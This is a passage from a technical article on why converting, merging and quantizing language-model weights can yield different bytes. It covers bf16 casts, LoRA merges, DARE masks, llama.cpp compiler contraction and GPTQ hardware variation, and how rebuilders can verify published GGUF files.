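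The service was meant to make models safer, and its official bot had made 42,657 contributions to repositories on the site. HiddenLayer did not show that anyone had exploited the weakness. It stopped before taking malicious action on the live service, and told Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards.

This particular weakness is less of a threat now. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only weights and a few simple kinds of data. Many developers also release their models as safetensors from the start, so no conversion is needed. But hosted converters for other formats are still in use, and a compromised one could alter a model. Because the conversion to safetensors only copies weights, anyone who still has the original file can detect any altered weight by loading the file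 in an isolated environment and comparing its tensors with the converted ones.

### Casts that undo fine-tuning

A cast can be exactly repeatable and still damage the model. *Lost in the BF16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) studies this in ternary models, which store most of their weights as −1, 0 or +1 with a shared scale. During fine-tuning, the training program keeps a more precise number, called a latent, for each of these codes. The code is −1 or +1 if the latent's magnitude exceeds a threshold of half the average magnitude in its tensor or row, and 0 otherwise.

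The three labs whose models were studied document export procedures that first cast the latents to bf16. Suppose neighboring bf16 values are one unit apart and a latent starts on one of them, 0.3 units below the threshold. Fine-tuning moves it up by 0.4 units, past the threshold, so its code changes from 0 to +1. The cast then rounds the latent to the nearest bf16 value, where it started, and the code goes back to 0.

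To measure the effect, Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned one model from each lab for 300 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested each model on 512 held-out problems, once using the fp32 latents and once after the documented export. For Microsoft's BitNet, exporting meant saving the model in bf16 and loading it again. Strict accuracy counts an answer only if it is in the format the model learned during fine-tuning, while the looser score uses the last number in the reply.

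| Model | Strict accuracy before export | Strict accuracy after export | Change in looser score | Code changes undone by the cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B-Base | 58.79% | 0.78% | −11.72 points | 96.3% |
| BitCPM-CANN-0.5B | 36.13% | 0.39% | −23.05 points | 95.3% |
| BitNet b1.58 2B-4T | 58.40% | 30.86% | +7.62 points | not measured |

For Falcon-E, the last column covers only codes that changed from 0 to −1 or +1. The strict scores overstate the damage. After export, Falcon-E used the trained format in 21.7% of its answers, down from 97.1%, but still got 47.07% right on the looser score. BitNet improved on that score. The drop in strict accuracy recurred with three new random seeds for each model, so it wasn't limited to one training run.

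The effect depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the latents. Sahai and colleagues deliberately used a low rate for Falcon-E, and don't recommend it for ordinary use. At the rate in the lab's own documentation, which is 160 times higher, the cast undid only 0.6% of the added codes and the researchers detected no loss of accuracy. At twice the low rate, the exported model scored 6.25 points higher than the original. The danger is greatest when fine-tuning makes very small changes, which a developer can't assume will survive the export.

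Sahai and colleagues ran the unmodified Falcon-E exporter on the lab's published latent weights and reproduced every tensor in all four official releases byte for byte. When they used more accurate fp32 arithmetic instead, between 0.96% and 1.77% of the codes changed. Many of the affected weights landed exactly on the threshold in bf16, where the rounding rule sends them to zero. Repeating the original export would not reveal this problem, because it rounds the weights the same way. To match a release exactly, a rebuilder must still use the same arithmetic as the publisher, even when more accurate arithmetic is available.

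The type of processor can matter too. Recomputing BitNet's 2.08 billion trained codes on a CPU instead of a GPU changed 852 of them, which would be enough to change the hash.

Sahai and colleagues propose saving the codes from training and writing them directly into the shipped file. In their tests, this kept strict accuracy within the 4-point margin they had set in advance. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for several 4-bit formats, using a tool that imitates the final format's rounding during training and then exports the model without another lossy conversion. With either method, the developer evaluates nearly the same model that users will run.

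### Merging an adapter into a model

Many people fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, they train two narrow grids of numbers, B and A, and leave the original tensor W alone. Together, B and A form an adapter. To produce a standalone model, a tool multiplies them and adds the result to W:

W′ = W + BA

Tools usually multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor before adding it to W. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. In a rank-16 adapter for it, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they contain 131,072 numbers. Each entry of BA is a sum of 16 products.

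The order of those additions can affect the result, because the computer may round after each one. In bf16, adding 1/256 to 1 gives a number exactly halfway between two values the format can represent, and the rounding rule takes it down to 1. Adding another 1/256 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 1/128, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078125.

Most merging tools do their arithmetic with PyTorch. Its results may vary between releases and platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026).

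An ordinary software update can also change where rounding happens. *Cast to fp32 if using bf16 weights on cpu during merge_and_unload* (snarayan21, 2024) changed how PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, merges bf16 weights on a CPU. The library now converts the weights to fp32, merges them and converts the result back to bf16. The change was meant to speed up merging, and in one test a merge took 8.8 seconds in bf16 and 0.14 seconds in fp32. But doing the intermediate steps in fp32 also means rounding less often, so the same adapter and model can produce different bytes before and after the update. A publisher should record the PEFT and PyTorch versions, the processor type, the scaling factor, the precision, and hashes of the model and adapter.

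It also matters whether the tool merges before or after rounding. Take a format that can store only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.14 and an adapter that adds 0.03:

- Merging first gives 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17, which rounds to 0.2.
- Rounding first turns 0.14 into 0.1. Adding 0.03 gives 0.13, which rounds back to 0.1.

A person could follow either procedure honestly, but in the second the adapter has no effect on the stored weight. This happens in practice when people merge adapters into models that already use 4-bit weights. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) describes how a naive merge deletes the adapter. Its proposed method trains only the scales and leaves all the 4-bit codes unchanged. The codes make up about 90% of the file, so a rebuilder could compare most of the file directly with the original model.

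Merging can change a model's output even at higher precision. In the forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, a user merged an fp32 adapter into a bf16 model. Only about 10% of the numbers in the model's final layer stayed the same, and some changed considerably. Someone replied that merging inevitably loses some precision. An evaluation of a model with a separate adapter therefore doesn't apply exactly to the merged file.

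### Averaging several models

People also combine whole models, often fine-tuned versions of the same original. Arcee AI's *mergekit* is a popular tool for this and supports more than a dozen methods. The simplest is a weighted average of the corresponding tensors:

W′ = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + … + wₙWₙ

The multipliers w₁ to wₙ normally add up to 1. With three or more models, the order of addition can change the last bits of the result, as it can inside an adapter. It is safest to keep the models in the same order and use the same version of the tool on the same type of processor.

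mergekit reads its instructions from a short configuration file, which names the models, the method, the multipliers and the precision of the arithmetic. This file is close to a complete recipe, and publishing it unchanged would help a rebuilder a great deal. It does not cover everything:

- The configuration may name a model by its address on Hugging Face, where the owner can replace the files. A rebuilder needs the exact revision or, better, the hashes.
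- The user chooses between a CPU and a GPU on the command line, so the publisher has to keep the full command as well.
- Some settings depend on the input models. With the chat template on "auto", for example, mergekit uses the template that is most common among them.
- If the models have different vocabularies, mergekit has to fill in weights for the missing tokens (pieces of text). It sometimes does so by averaging the weights of the models that have them.

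A merge can also have several stages, each using the output of the one before. If the tool saves an intermediate model in bf16, it rounds the weights an extra time, so a rebuilder has to save and reload at the same points. The passthrough method does no arithmetic. It copies whole tensors from the input models, usually to stack their layers in a new arrangement, so anyone can repeat it exactly if the precision stays the same.

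### Merges that use random numbers

Random choices cause much larger differences than rounding does. Yu, Yu and colleagues introduced a merging method called DARE, for "drop and rescale". It starts from the changes that fine-tuning made to a model, D = W(fine-tuned) − W(original). It then sets each change to zero with probability p, and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p to make up for the loss:

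W′ = W(original) + M × D / (1 − p)

M is the mask, a grid of random ones and zeros that marks which changes to keep. If p is 0.9, the tool keeps about one change in ten and multiplies it by ten. The tool can then combine the remaining changes from several models, and because there are fewer of them, they are less likely to interfere with one another.

With p at 0.9, two honest rebuilders who use different masks will get files that differ in about 18% of the weights that fine-tuning changed. That is the chance that one keeps a particular change and the other drops it (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Each of those weights will differ by ten times the original change.

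Computers normally generate such random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed should give the same mask. But recording the seed may not be enough. The forum post *DARE random pruning bug* quotes the function that PEFT uses to draw the mask, and that function doesn't accept a seed. It uses PyTorch's shared random number generator, so the mask also depends on every earlier draw from that generator. If a new version of the tool processes the tensors in a different order, each tensor gets a different mask. PyTorch's documentation also warns that a CPU and a GPU may give different results from identical seeds.

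Publishing the mask itself would be more reliable. It takes one bit per weight, so the mask for a model with eight billion weights is about 1 GB, or roughly half that compressed if p is 0.9. A rebuilder could treat it as another input file with its own hash and would only have to repeat the ordinary arithmetic.

A published mask or seed doesn't prove that the publisher chose it innocently. A malicious publisher could try thousands of seeds and release the merge that behaved worst in some situation, and every rebuilder would get a match. Publishers could reduce this risk by computing the seed from the hashes of the input models, which would leave them much less choice.

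## Why two honest quantizations can differ, and how to make them agree

llama.cpp's quantizer uses no random numbers, so a rebuilder doesn't need a seed or a mask. Even so, two people can give it the same weights and the same recipe and get different files. For most formats, the quantizer tries several scales for each small group of weights and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error. Sometimes two scales are almost equally good, and a difference in the last digit of a calculation changes which one goes into the file.

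### Searching for a scale

In block quantization, each short block of weights has its own scale, s. The code q for a weight w is the whole number nearest to w ÷ s, and the rounding error is w − sq. A good scale keeps the total squared error small:

E = (w₁ − sq₁)² + (w₂ − sq₂)² + … + (wₙ − sqₙ)²

Take a block with the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.12 and 0.04, in a format whose largest code is 7. An obvious scale to try is 0.1, because 7 × 0.1 is exactly the largest weight. Suppose the quantizer also tries 0.105. Both scales give the same codes, but the errors differ:

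| Weight | Code | Value at scale 0.1 | Squared error | Value at scale 0.105 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.735 | 0.001225 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.0004 | −0.315 | 0.000025 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.105 | 0.000225 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Total | | | 0.0024 | | 0.003075 |

The search keeps 0.1. The larger scale fits the two middle weights better, but it overshoots the largest weight by 0.035.

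Neither scale is the best possible one. For a fixed set of codes, the error is smallest when

s = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ) / (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

Here that gives 5.98 ÷ 59, or about 0.1014, with an error of about 0.0023. A new scale can change the codes, and new codes have a different best scale, so a quantizer can't rely on this formula alone and still has to compare several candidates.

An importance matrix changes the comparison by multiplying each squared error by a number that reflects how much the weight matters. If the weight −0.32 counts ten times as much as the other three, the error is 0.0060 at scale 0.1 and 0.0033 at scale 0.105, so the search now picks 0.105. The stored bytes therefore depend on the importance matrix even when the codes are the same.

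Real formats are more elaborate. The most popular ones in llama.cpp are the k-quants, which group weights into superblocks of 256. In the 4-bit version, Q4_K, each superblock has eight blocks of 32 weights, and each block has a scale and a minimum, so the codes can cover a range that isn't centered on zero. The scales and minimums are stored as 6-bit codes, and two 16-bit numbers shared by the whole superblock convert them back to ordinary values. The 256 weight codes take 128 bytes, the block scales and minimums take 12, and the two shared numbers take 4, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. A change in either shared number can change every weight in the superblock.

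Q8_0, an 8-bit format, is much simpler. The quantizer divides the largest weight in each block by 127, uses the result as the scale and rounds the scaled weights. It doesn't search among candidate scales, so there are no near-ties between them.

GGUF defines how a program turns codes back into weights, but not how a quantizer should choose those codes. According to its documentation, rlx, a separate GGUF encoder written in Rust, produces the same bytes as llama.cpp for Q8_0 and four other simple formats. For k-quants it uses a simpler search, and its documentation describes the quality as slightly lower. The resulting files are valid but wouldn't match llama.cpp's, so a download page that lists only "Q4_K" doesn't identify the method used to choose the codes.

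### How a compiler can change the result

Computers normally round after every arithmetic operation. Many processors have an instruction called a fused multiply-add, which calculates a × b + c and rounds only once. A compiler can replace a separate multiplication and addition with this instruction, a change called floating-point contraction. It usually makes a program faster and often makes the result slightly more accurate.

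The effect is easiest to see in arithmetic that keeps only three significant digits. In 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61, the exact product is 5.6088.

- With two roundings, the computer first rounds the product to 5.61. Subtracting 5.61 leaves 0.
- With one rounding, it subtracts 5.61 from 5.6088 and gets −0.0012.

Suppose a quantizer subtracts the smallest error so far from the error of a new scale, and switches to the new scale if the result is negative. It would keep the old scale in the first case and switch in the second, even though both programs followed the same instructions correctly.

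llama.cpp does this arithmetic with about seven significant digits, so two scales have to be extremely close before contraction can affect the choice. But a model with eight billion weights has 250 million blocks of 32, and the search compares several candidates for each. Some of those comparisons will almost certainly be close enough.

A slightly different scale can change the codes too. At a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.25 is exactly halfway between the codes 2 and 3. At 0.1001 it rounds to 2, and at 0.0999 it rounds to 3.

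Compilers differ in whether they use contraction by default. Clang has it on even in its standard C mode, as Petersen (2025) explained in *configure* to the developers of musl, a C library. The patch proposed there turned it off explicitly. A proposal to the C++ standards committee, *Reproducible floating-point results*, describes the same trouble at banks, where staff approve a set of financial figures on one kind of computer and then get different figures on another.

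### The same model on two processors

Liu and Tsai tested how much this matters for model files. They took one 16-bit GGUF file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and checked that its hash was the same on both of their machines, an Apple M4 (arm64) and a Linux workstation (x86). They compiled llama.cpp release b10448 with Clang on the Apple machine and with GCC on the workstation. On each machine they made one build with the default settings and one with contraction turned off. They then quantized the model to four formats, without an importance matrix.

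This gave 16 combinations of machine, build and format. Liu and Tsai ran each combination ten times, and its hash was the same every time. The number of processor threads did not affect the hash.

Borio (2026), in *Re-quantizing a local model, 14× faster*, also got repeatable results on a single machine, and used this repeatability to save time on an 81 GB version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Borio's modified quantizer, part of a different program called ds4, copies unchanged tensors from an earlier build and quantizes only the rest. In one test it copied 1,310 tensors and regenerated 18, which took five and a half minutes instead of about eighty. Borio also built the same version from scratch, and all 1,328 tensors were identical.

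Borio concludes that the same weights, precision and importance matrix always give the same bytes. That holds for repeated runs of one program on one machine, but Liu and Tsai's results show that it isn't true in general. The default builds on their two machines produced different files for three of the four formats:

| Format | Searches for a scale | Default builds | Contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|
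| Q4_K_M | yes | different | identical |
| Q5_K_M | yes | different | identical |
| IQ4_XS | yes | different | identical |
| Q8_0 | no | identical | identical |

The files differed because the compilers could use different processor instructions. Release b10448 compiles its quantization code for a basic x86 processor, which has no fused multiply-add instruction, so the compiler can't contract anything. arm64 processors have the instruction, and Clang uses it by default. The default x86 build therefore produced exactly the same files as the two builds with contraction off, and only the default arm64 build produced different ones.

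The test changed the processor and the compiler together, so their effects could be hard to tell apart. But in a separate test with an older release, Liu and Tsai found that GCC and Clang gave matching results on arm64. This suggests that the available instructions matter more than which compiler is used, at least for those two.

Liu and Tsai also compared the two arm64 builds on larger models, with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, and the share of differing bytes grew with model size. They didn't repeat the comparison between machines on these larger models.

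Turning off contraction had almost no effect on quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The Q4_K_M file from the default arm64 build scored 10.744, and the one built with contraction off scored 10.750, which is 0.06% higher. With a standard error of 0.005, the difference of 0.006 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They tested only one model and one format this way, but there's no obvious reason to expect a large loss elsewhere, since when two scales are nearly tied, either build may pick the slightly better one.

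### Why stripping metadata does not help

When Liu and Tsai located the differences between their Q4_K_M files, the metadata was already identical and every difference was in the quantized weights. These differences can't be stripped out the way Debian strips leftover timestamps from its packages, because programs run correctly without the timestamps but a model needs its weights. The bytes that store block scales were the most likely to differ, at about 1 in 800. The bytes that store weight codes differed less often, at about 1 in 2,900, but made up 73% of the differing bytes because there are many more of them. This fits the explanation above, in which a search picks a different scale and some of the codes in the block then change too.

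Nobody can strip those bytes without removing part of the model. A tool could round both files to a coarser precision before comparing them, but it would then also miss small deliberate changes. Liu and Tsai conclude that the two remaining remedies are to stop the environment from affecting the output or to record the environment so that a rebuilder can recreate it.

Standardizing metadata still helps a little. When the user supplies an importance matrix, llama.cpp writes that file's path into the GGUF metadata. Two people with different folder names will therefore get different hashes for the whole file even if every weight matches. A publisher can avoid this by using a relative path that others can copy.

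### Pull request 25353

Pull request 25353, a proposed change to llama.cpp, would remove the cause of the difference by compiling the quantization code with the option `-ffp-contract=off`. A developer with the username theadamdanielsson opened it in July 2026. The option would apply to only one source file, `ggml-quants.c`, so the compiler could still use fused instructions in the rest of the program.

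The same developer had traced the problem to contraction, and Liu and Tsai reproduced the finding independently. They recommend merging the change, which was still open in September 2026 and may have been merged since. The developer also maintains ggufpacker, a tool that packages the inputs to a quantization so that others can repeat it.

Anyone can compile llama.cpp with the option without waiting for the maintainers to merge the change. For recent releases, a rebuilder with an arm64 Mac can use it to match files from an ordinary x86 build. If the publisher made the file on a Mac with the default settings, the rebuilder instead needs an arm64 processor and a build with contraction on. If the maintainers merge the change, default arm64 builds will start producing different files, and rebuilders will need to know whether a release came before or after the merge.

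llama.cpp's maintainers have already accepted something similar in another part of the program. Gerganov (2025), in *metal : disable fast math in all quantize kernels*, turned off a set of arithmetic shortcuts in the code that quantizes data on Apple's graphics processors. That code is separate from the tool that writes quantized files, so the change doesn't solve this problem, but it is a precedent for choosing stricter arithmetic in a quantizer.

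The option doesn't cover every difference between machines. Liu and Tsai found two more:

- Release b3772 compiles the quantizer for whatever processor the user has, with all the instructions that processor offers. Two x86 computers of different ages could therefore produce different files from the same source code. With contraction off, the two test machines agreed on the Q4_K_M weights for this release too.
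- In release b9222, arm64 and x86 builds stored different codes in Q8_0 for blocks that contain only zeros. The scale of such a block is zero, so the quantizer has to round the result of 0 ÷ 0, and the two processors do this differently. Both codes turn back into zero when the model runs, so the models are numerically the same, but the hashes don't match.

The second difference would be easy to fix by always writing the same code for a block of zeros. Other compilers, Windows builds and less common CPUs could introduce other differences, so a publisher who turns contraction off should still record the release, the compiler and the CPU type. llama.cpp quantizes on the CPU even in builds that support GPUs, so the GPU shouldn't affect this step, although Liu and Tsai didn't test such builds.

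### Recomputing an importance matrix

In these tests, turning contraction off fixed the scale search but not the importance matrix. To make that matrix, llama.cpp runs the model on sample text and, for each column of each tensor, sums the squares of the inputs over the whole text. Errors in columns with large inputs affect the output more, so the quantizer gives those errors more weight.

Those inputs come from many layers of arithmetic, each of which adds up thousands of numbers. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of search systems for language models, explains that the order of these additions depends on the hardware, the number of threads, the batch size and the kernels, which are the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. As in adapter merging, a different order can change the last digits of the total.

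Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the published importance matrix for a quantized version of Qwen3.5-0.8B. They used the same 16-bit weights, the same release of llama.cpp and the same sample text, whose hash matched. The matrix has 186 entries, one for each tensor it covers. The token counts matched in all of them, so both runs had processed the same amount of text, but no entry had identical values.

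The recomputed values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.0055% on both the arm64 and the x86 machine, and the two machines' values differed from each other by about 0.0022%. Turning off contraction made no difference on arm64. The publisher presumably ran the model in a way that Liu and Tsai didn't test, and a graphics processor seems a likely candidate.

Liu and Tsai reproduced every tensor when they used the published matrix. When they used their own, very slightly different matrix and kept all the other settings, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. A tensor counts as changed if even one byte differs, so this doesn't mean that 42% of the weights changed. But a single changed byte also changes the file's hash, so the hash can't be used to check a file rebuilt with a different matrix.

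The publisher therefore has to supply the exact matrix, not just the sample text, and include the matrix's hash in the signed record of the conversion so that nobody can later substitute another one. If the publisher deletes the matrix, outsiders may never be able to verify the file, even if they have everything else.

The matrix is easy to supply because it is small. It has one value per column, so a tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 importance values.

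A hash shows which matrix the publisher used, but not whether the publisher computed it honestly. Rebuilders could roughly check this by recomputing the matrix from the stated text and confirming that the values are close. The results for Qwen3.5-0.8B suggest that honest values would usually agree to within about one part in ten thousand. That estimate comes from a single model, though, and a dishonest publisher might still make useful changes within the tolerance.

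### GPTQ and its chain of corrections

Other popular quantizers run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. GPTQ is one of the best known. It chooses codes that keep the output of each layer close to the original, even if some individual weights end up further from their original values. It handles each layer roughly as follows:

1. Run sample text through the model and collect the layer's inputs in a grid X, with one column per token.
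2. Compute H = XXᵀ, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs tends to rise and fall together. Add a small amount, called damping, to its diagonal so that the next step doesn't fail.
3. Invert H and split the result into a triangular form, using a standard method called Cholesky factorization.
4. Go through the columns of weights in order. Round each weight, then adjust the weights in the same row that are still waiting, to make up for the error.

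If rounding weight i leaves an error e, the adjustment to each later weight j is

wⱼ ← wⱼ − e × (H⁻¹)ᵢⱼ / (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the part of H that covers the weights not yet rounded.

These adjustments make GPTQ much more sensitive to small differences than llama.cpp's block search, where a change in one block usually stays there. Take three weights, 2.4, 1.3 and 0.6, with whole numbers as the only allowed values, and suppose that half of each error goes to the next weight. The first weight rounds to 2 and leaves an error of 0.4, so the second becomes 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. This is exactly halfway between 1 and 2, and a difference in the last digit can send it either way:

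- If it rounds down to 1, the error is 0.5. The third weight becomes 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, which rounds to 1. The codes are 2, 1, 1.
- If it rounds up to 2, the error is −0.5. The third weight becomes 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, which rounds to 0. The codes are 2, 2, 0.

In a real layer, the change would continue through thousands of later columns. But both sets of codes add up to 4, so the layer's output will be about the same when the three inputs are similar. The model's quality may hardly change even if a large share of its codes do.

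In *SHq*, Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026) quantized Qwen3-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ, using their own number format. Repeating the run with the same code, inputs and GPU type gave identical results. When they repeated one run a week later, every weight matched.

They then changed the type of GPU. In another run they kept the GPU but halved the number of columns that GPTQ processes before it passes the accumulated corrections on to the rest of the layer. Mathematically this makes no difference, because it only changes the order of the additions. They measured quality with KL divergence, which shows how far the quantized model's predictions are from the original's (lower is better).

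| GPTQ run | Weights that differ from the first run | KL divergence (millinats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | – | 62.65 |
| H200, half the batch of columns | 41% | 61.89 |
| Nvidia L40S | 42% | 66.03 |
| Nvidia RTX A6000 | 42% | 61.84 |

About two fifths of the weights changed each time, but the quality was nearly the same. The L40S score was worse only because of one passage in the test text. Without that passage, it was 1.4% better than the first run's. None of the differences met the standard Helcig and colleagues had set for treating a result as real.

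For comparison, contraction changed 0.22% of the weights in Liu and Tsai's Q4_K_M file. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and formats differ, but the gap is very large. A rebuilder who uses the wrong GPU for a GPTQ model shouldn't expect the codes to match even approximately.

The repeat runs are more encouraging. A rebuilder who rents the publisher's type of GPU and uses exactly the same software has a reasonable chance of a bit-for-bit match. But Helcig and colleagues tested only one model and one setup, so their results don't show what happens when the driver or a library version changes.

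### AWQ, which nobody seems to have tested

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) is simpler. It finds the columns of weights that receive the largest inputs and multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding, so that their rounding errors are proportionally smaller. Dividing the corresponding inputs by the same factor cancels the change when the model runs.

Suppose the scale is 0.1 and an important weight is 0.34. Without AWQ, the weight is stored as the code 3, which decodes to 0.30, an error of 0.04. If AWQ first doubles the weight to 0.68, it is stored as the code 7, which decodes to 0.70. The input to that weight is halved to compensate, so the effective weight is 0.35 and the error is 0.01. Other weights in the block can lose accuracy if the doubling forces the block to use a larger scale, so AWQ tries a range of factors and keeps the ones that give the smallest error in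 the layer's output.

According to *AWQ* (2023), the method needs only the average magnitude of the inputs from the sample text, so it can use about a tenth as much text as GPTQ. Its quality also depends less on the kind of text. When the sample and test text came from different sources, perplexity rose by 0.5 to 0.6 for AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 for GPTQ.

Two runs may produce different bytes despite this stability in quality. AWQ computes its averages on a GPU and then compares candidates, so near ties can arise, as in llama.cpp. If two GPUs lead to different factors, many codes in the layer could change at once. AWQ doesn't carry corrections from one column to the next, so its differences may well be smaller than GPTQ's. No published test appears to have rebuilt an AWQ model and compared it bit for bit, either on one type of GPU or across several. Liu and Tsai left both GPTQ and AWQ out of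 their experiments.

An AWQ publisher could probably make rebuilding easier by publishing the chosen factors with the model. A rebuilder would then only have to multiply, round and pack the weights, which an ordinary processor can do.

The same approach wouldn't work as well for GPTQ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, H has 16.8 million entries and takes about 67 MB at 32 bits each, and a large model has well over a hundred such layers. Even with H, a rebuilder would have to repeat the corrections in the same order. In the run with half the batch of columns, 41% of the weights changed even though the GPU and inputs were the same.

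### What else varies in GPU quantization

The choice of sample text is the largest source of variation and the easiest to remove. Quantizers often pick passages at random from a large collection. The experiments in *Rethinking Post-Training Quantization* (2025), for example, used 128 random samples of 2,048 tokens each for an existing method, SpQR. That paper's own method avoids the problem by using no sample text, though users may not want to change methods for this reason alone.

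People sometimes call a quantizer deterministic if it makes no random choices after the calibration text is picked. Helcig and colleagues' results show that such a quantizer can still give different codes on different hardware. *REAL-Q* (2026) uses "deterministic" in this sense for its own method and the ones it compares with. In its test on Qwen3-0.6B, perplexity varied by only about 0.2% across five different random samples. This is useful evidence about quality, but the test didn't compare bytes or types of GPU.

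Publishing the samples as tokens, in the order the quantizer used them, is safer than recording the random seed and the version of the text collection. A set of 128 samples of 2,048 tokens each contains 262,144 tokens, or about 1 MB at four bytes per token. The order matters because GPTQ adds up its table H over all the samples, and a different order can change the last digits.

Software libraries are harder to hold constant. GPTQ uses library routines for matrix products and factorization, and these differ between GPU makers and between versions. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) reports that GPTQ's Cholesky step failed on Intel GPUs and produced invalid numbers. The researchers moved that step to the CPU and turned off PyTorch's automatic code optimizer. Their public release includes the program that generates the sample text but not the full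 software environments for the Intel GPUs, so an outsider who wanted the same bytes would have to reconstruct those environments.

Their settings also show how a small numerical difference could have a large effect. The damping started at 0.05 and could rise in steps of 0.01, which lets a quantizer try again with more damping if the factorization fails. For a borderline matrix, the factorization might succeed on one GPU and fail on another, and the two runs would then use different damping for the whole layer. It would help if publishers recorded the final damping value for each layer, not just the starting one.

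### What deterministic GPU kernels could offer

Researchers have recently done a lot of work on making GPUs give repeatable results, mostly for running models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's output, even when the model always picks its most likely next word. Some newer kernels keep the order of additions the same so that the batch size no longer affects the output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) work on the harder problem of getting the same output from different types of GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

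A quantizer runs the model on sample text, and such kernels could help with that step. If they produced identical inputs for every layer, and the quantizer also summed its statistics in a fixed order, two people could compute the same importance matrix or AWQ averages. GPTQ would also need fixed kernels for its matrix products, factorization and corrections.

A quantizer could also collect its statistics using integer arithmetic. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, provided the total isn't too large to store, and *Signed but Steerable* notes that models can run on integers alone with identical results on different devices. But using integers changes the numbers the model computes, so the quantized file would differ somewhat from the one today's tools produce, and somebody would have to check that its quality held up.

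For now, the publisher of a GPTQ or AWQ model can record the GPU type, all the software versions and the exact sample tokens, and outsiders can try to recreate that setup. Where that fails, Liu and Tsai suggest attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users would then have to trust the hardware instead of repeating the quantization.

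## Rebuilding model files that are already published

Few publishers of quantized models have planned for anyone to rebuild their files, so a rebuilder has to work out the inputs from the download page, the other files in the same repository and the shipped file itself. When Liu and Tsai tried this on popular models, the download page was almost never enough. The missing pieces were small, however, and once they had supplied them, most of the rebuilt files matched the published ones.

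### From a download page to a comparison

A good page to start from is bartowski's *granite-4.2-8b-GGUF*, which offers IBM's language model Granite 4.2 8B in 23 quantized versions. The page recommends the 5.54 GB Q4_K_M file for most people. To check that file, a rebuilder would do the following:

1. Get the full-precision source. The repository includes the model in bf16, as a 17.59 GB GGUF file. This is the publisher's own conversion, so the rebuilder should also repeat the conversion from IBM's checkpoint. The page links to granite-4.2-8b as the original model but lists granite-4.1-8b-base as the base model, and a rebuilder who started from the second one would have the wrong weights.
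2. Identify the release of the tool. The page gives it as llama.cpp b10603. Where a page gives no release, the upload date at least narrows the choice.
3. Read the recipe from the file's header. "Q4_K_M" is the name of a preset, a set of rules by which llama.cpp picks a format for each tensor, and a publisher can override it. According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the GGUF specification, the header lists the name, dimensions and format of every tensor before the weights begin. The rebuilder can therefore read the recipe without downloading the whole file. Liu and Tsai needed only the first 8 to 16 MB of each model.
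4. Fetch the importance matrix, which is a separate file in the same repository. The sample text is there too, but recomputing the matrix from it would give slightly different values. The quantizer can record which matrix it used in a header entry that Debian's *quantize.cpp* defines as `quantize.imatrix.file`.
5. Choose the build settings. The page doesn't give the publisher's compiler or processor. For a recent release, the best first guess is an ordinary x86 build, or an arm64 build with floating-point contraction turned off. If that fails, the next thing to try is a default arm64 build.
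6. Run the quantizer. Debian's *llama-quantize*, the tool's manual page, describes an option for each input. `--imatrix` takes the matrix, and `--tensor-type-file` takes a list of tensors with the format for each. `--dry-run` calculates the size of the output without quantizing anything, so it can expose some wrong recipes in advance.
7. Compare the two files tensor by tensor, using a SHA-256 hash of each tensor's data. The hashes of the whole files will usually differ because of the importance matrix's file path, so the rebuilder should also compare the metadata entry by entry and accept a difference only in that path.

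Liu and Tsai left the metadata out of their comparison, so when they report that a file matches bit for bit, they mean that its tensors match. Their results would not show an altered chat template.

The header also doesn't record every option the publisher used. For example, `--exclude-weights` makes the quantizer ignore the importance matrix for chosen tensors. This doesn't change the format of those tensors, so the list in the header stays the same. A rebuilder who has everything else right could still get different bytes in a few tensors and would have to guess why.

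*GGUF Clone*, a tool on PyPI, already automates some of this work. It reads the formats from an existing GGUF file, fetches the matching importance matrix and quantizes another model the same way. The tool is meant to copy a good recipe to a new model, and according to its documentation the results are "functionally equivalent", a weaker standard than identical bytes. It takes the most common format in the file as the default and works out the exceptions by rules of thumb. A rebuilder could use it to save typing, but would still have to check the resulting formats against the header.

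### One model, tensor by tensor

Liu and Tsai followed these steps for the Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba. The publisher was again bartowski, and the page listed release b9222. The file has 335 tensors.

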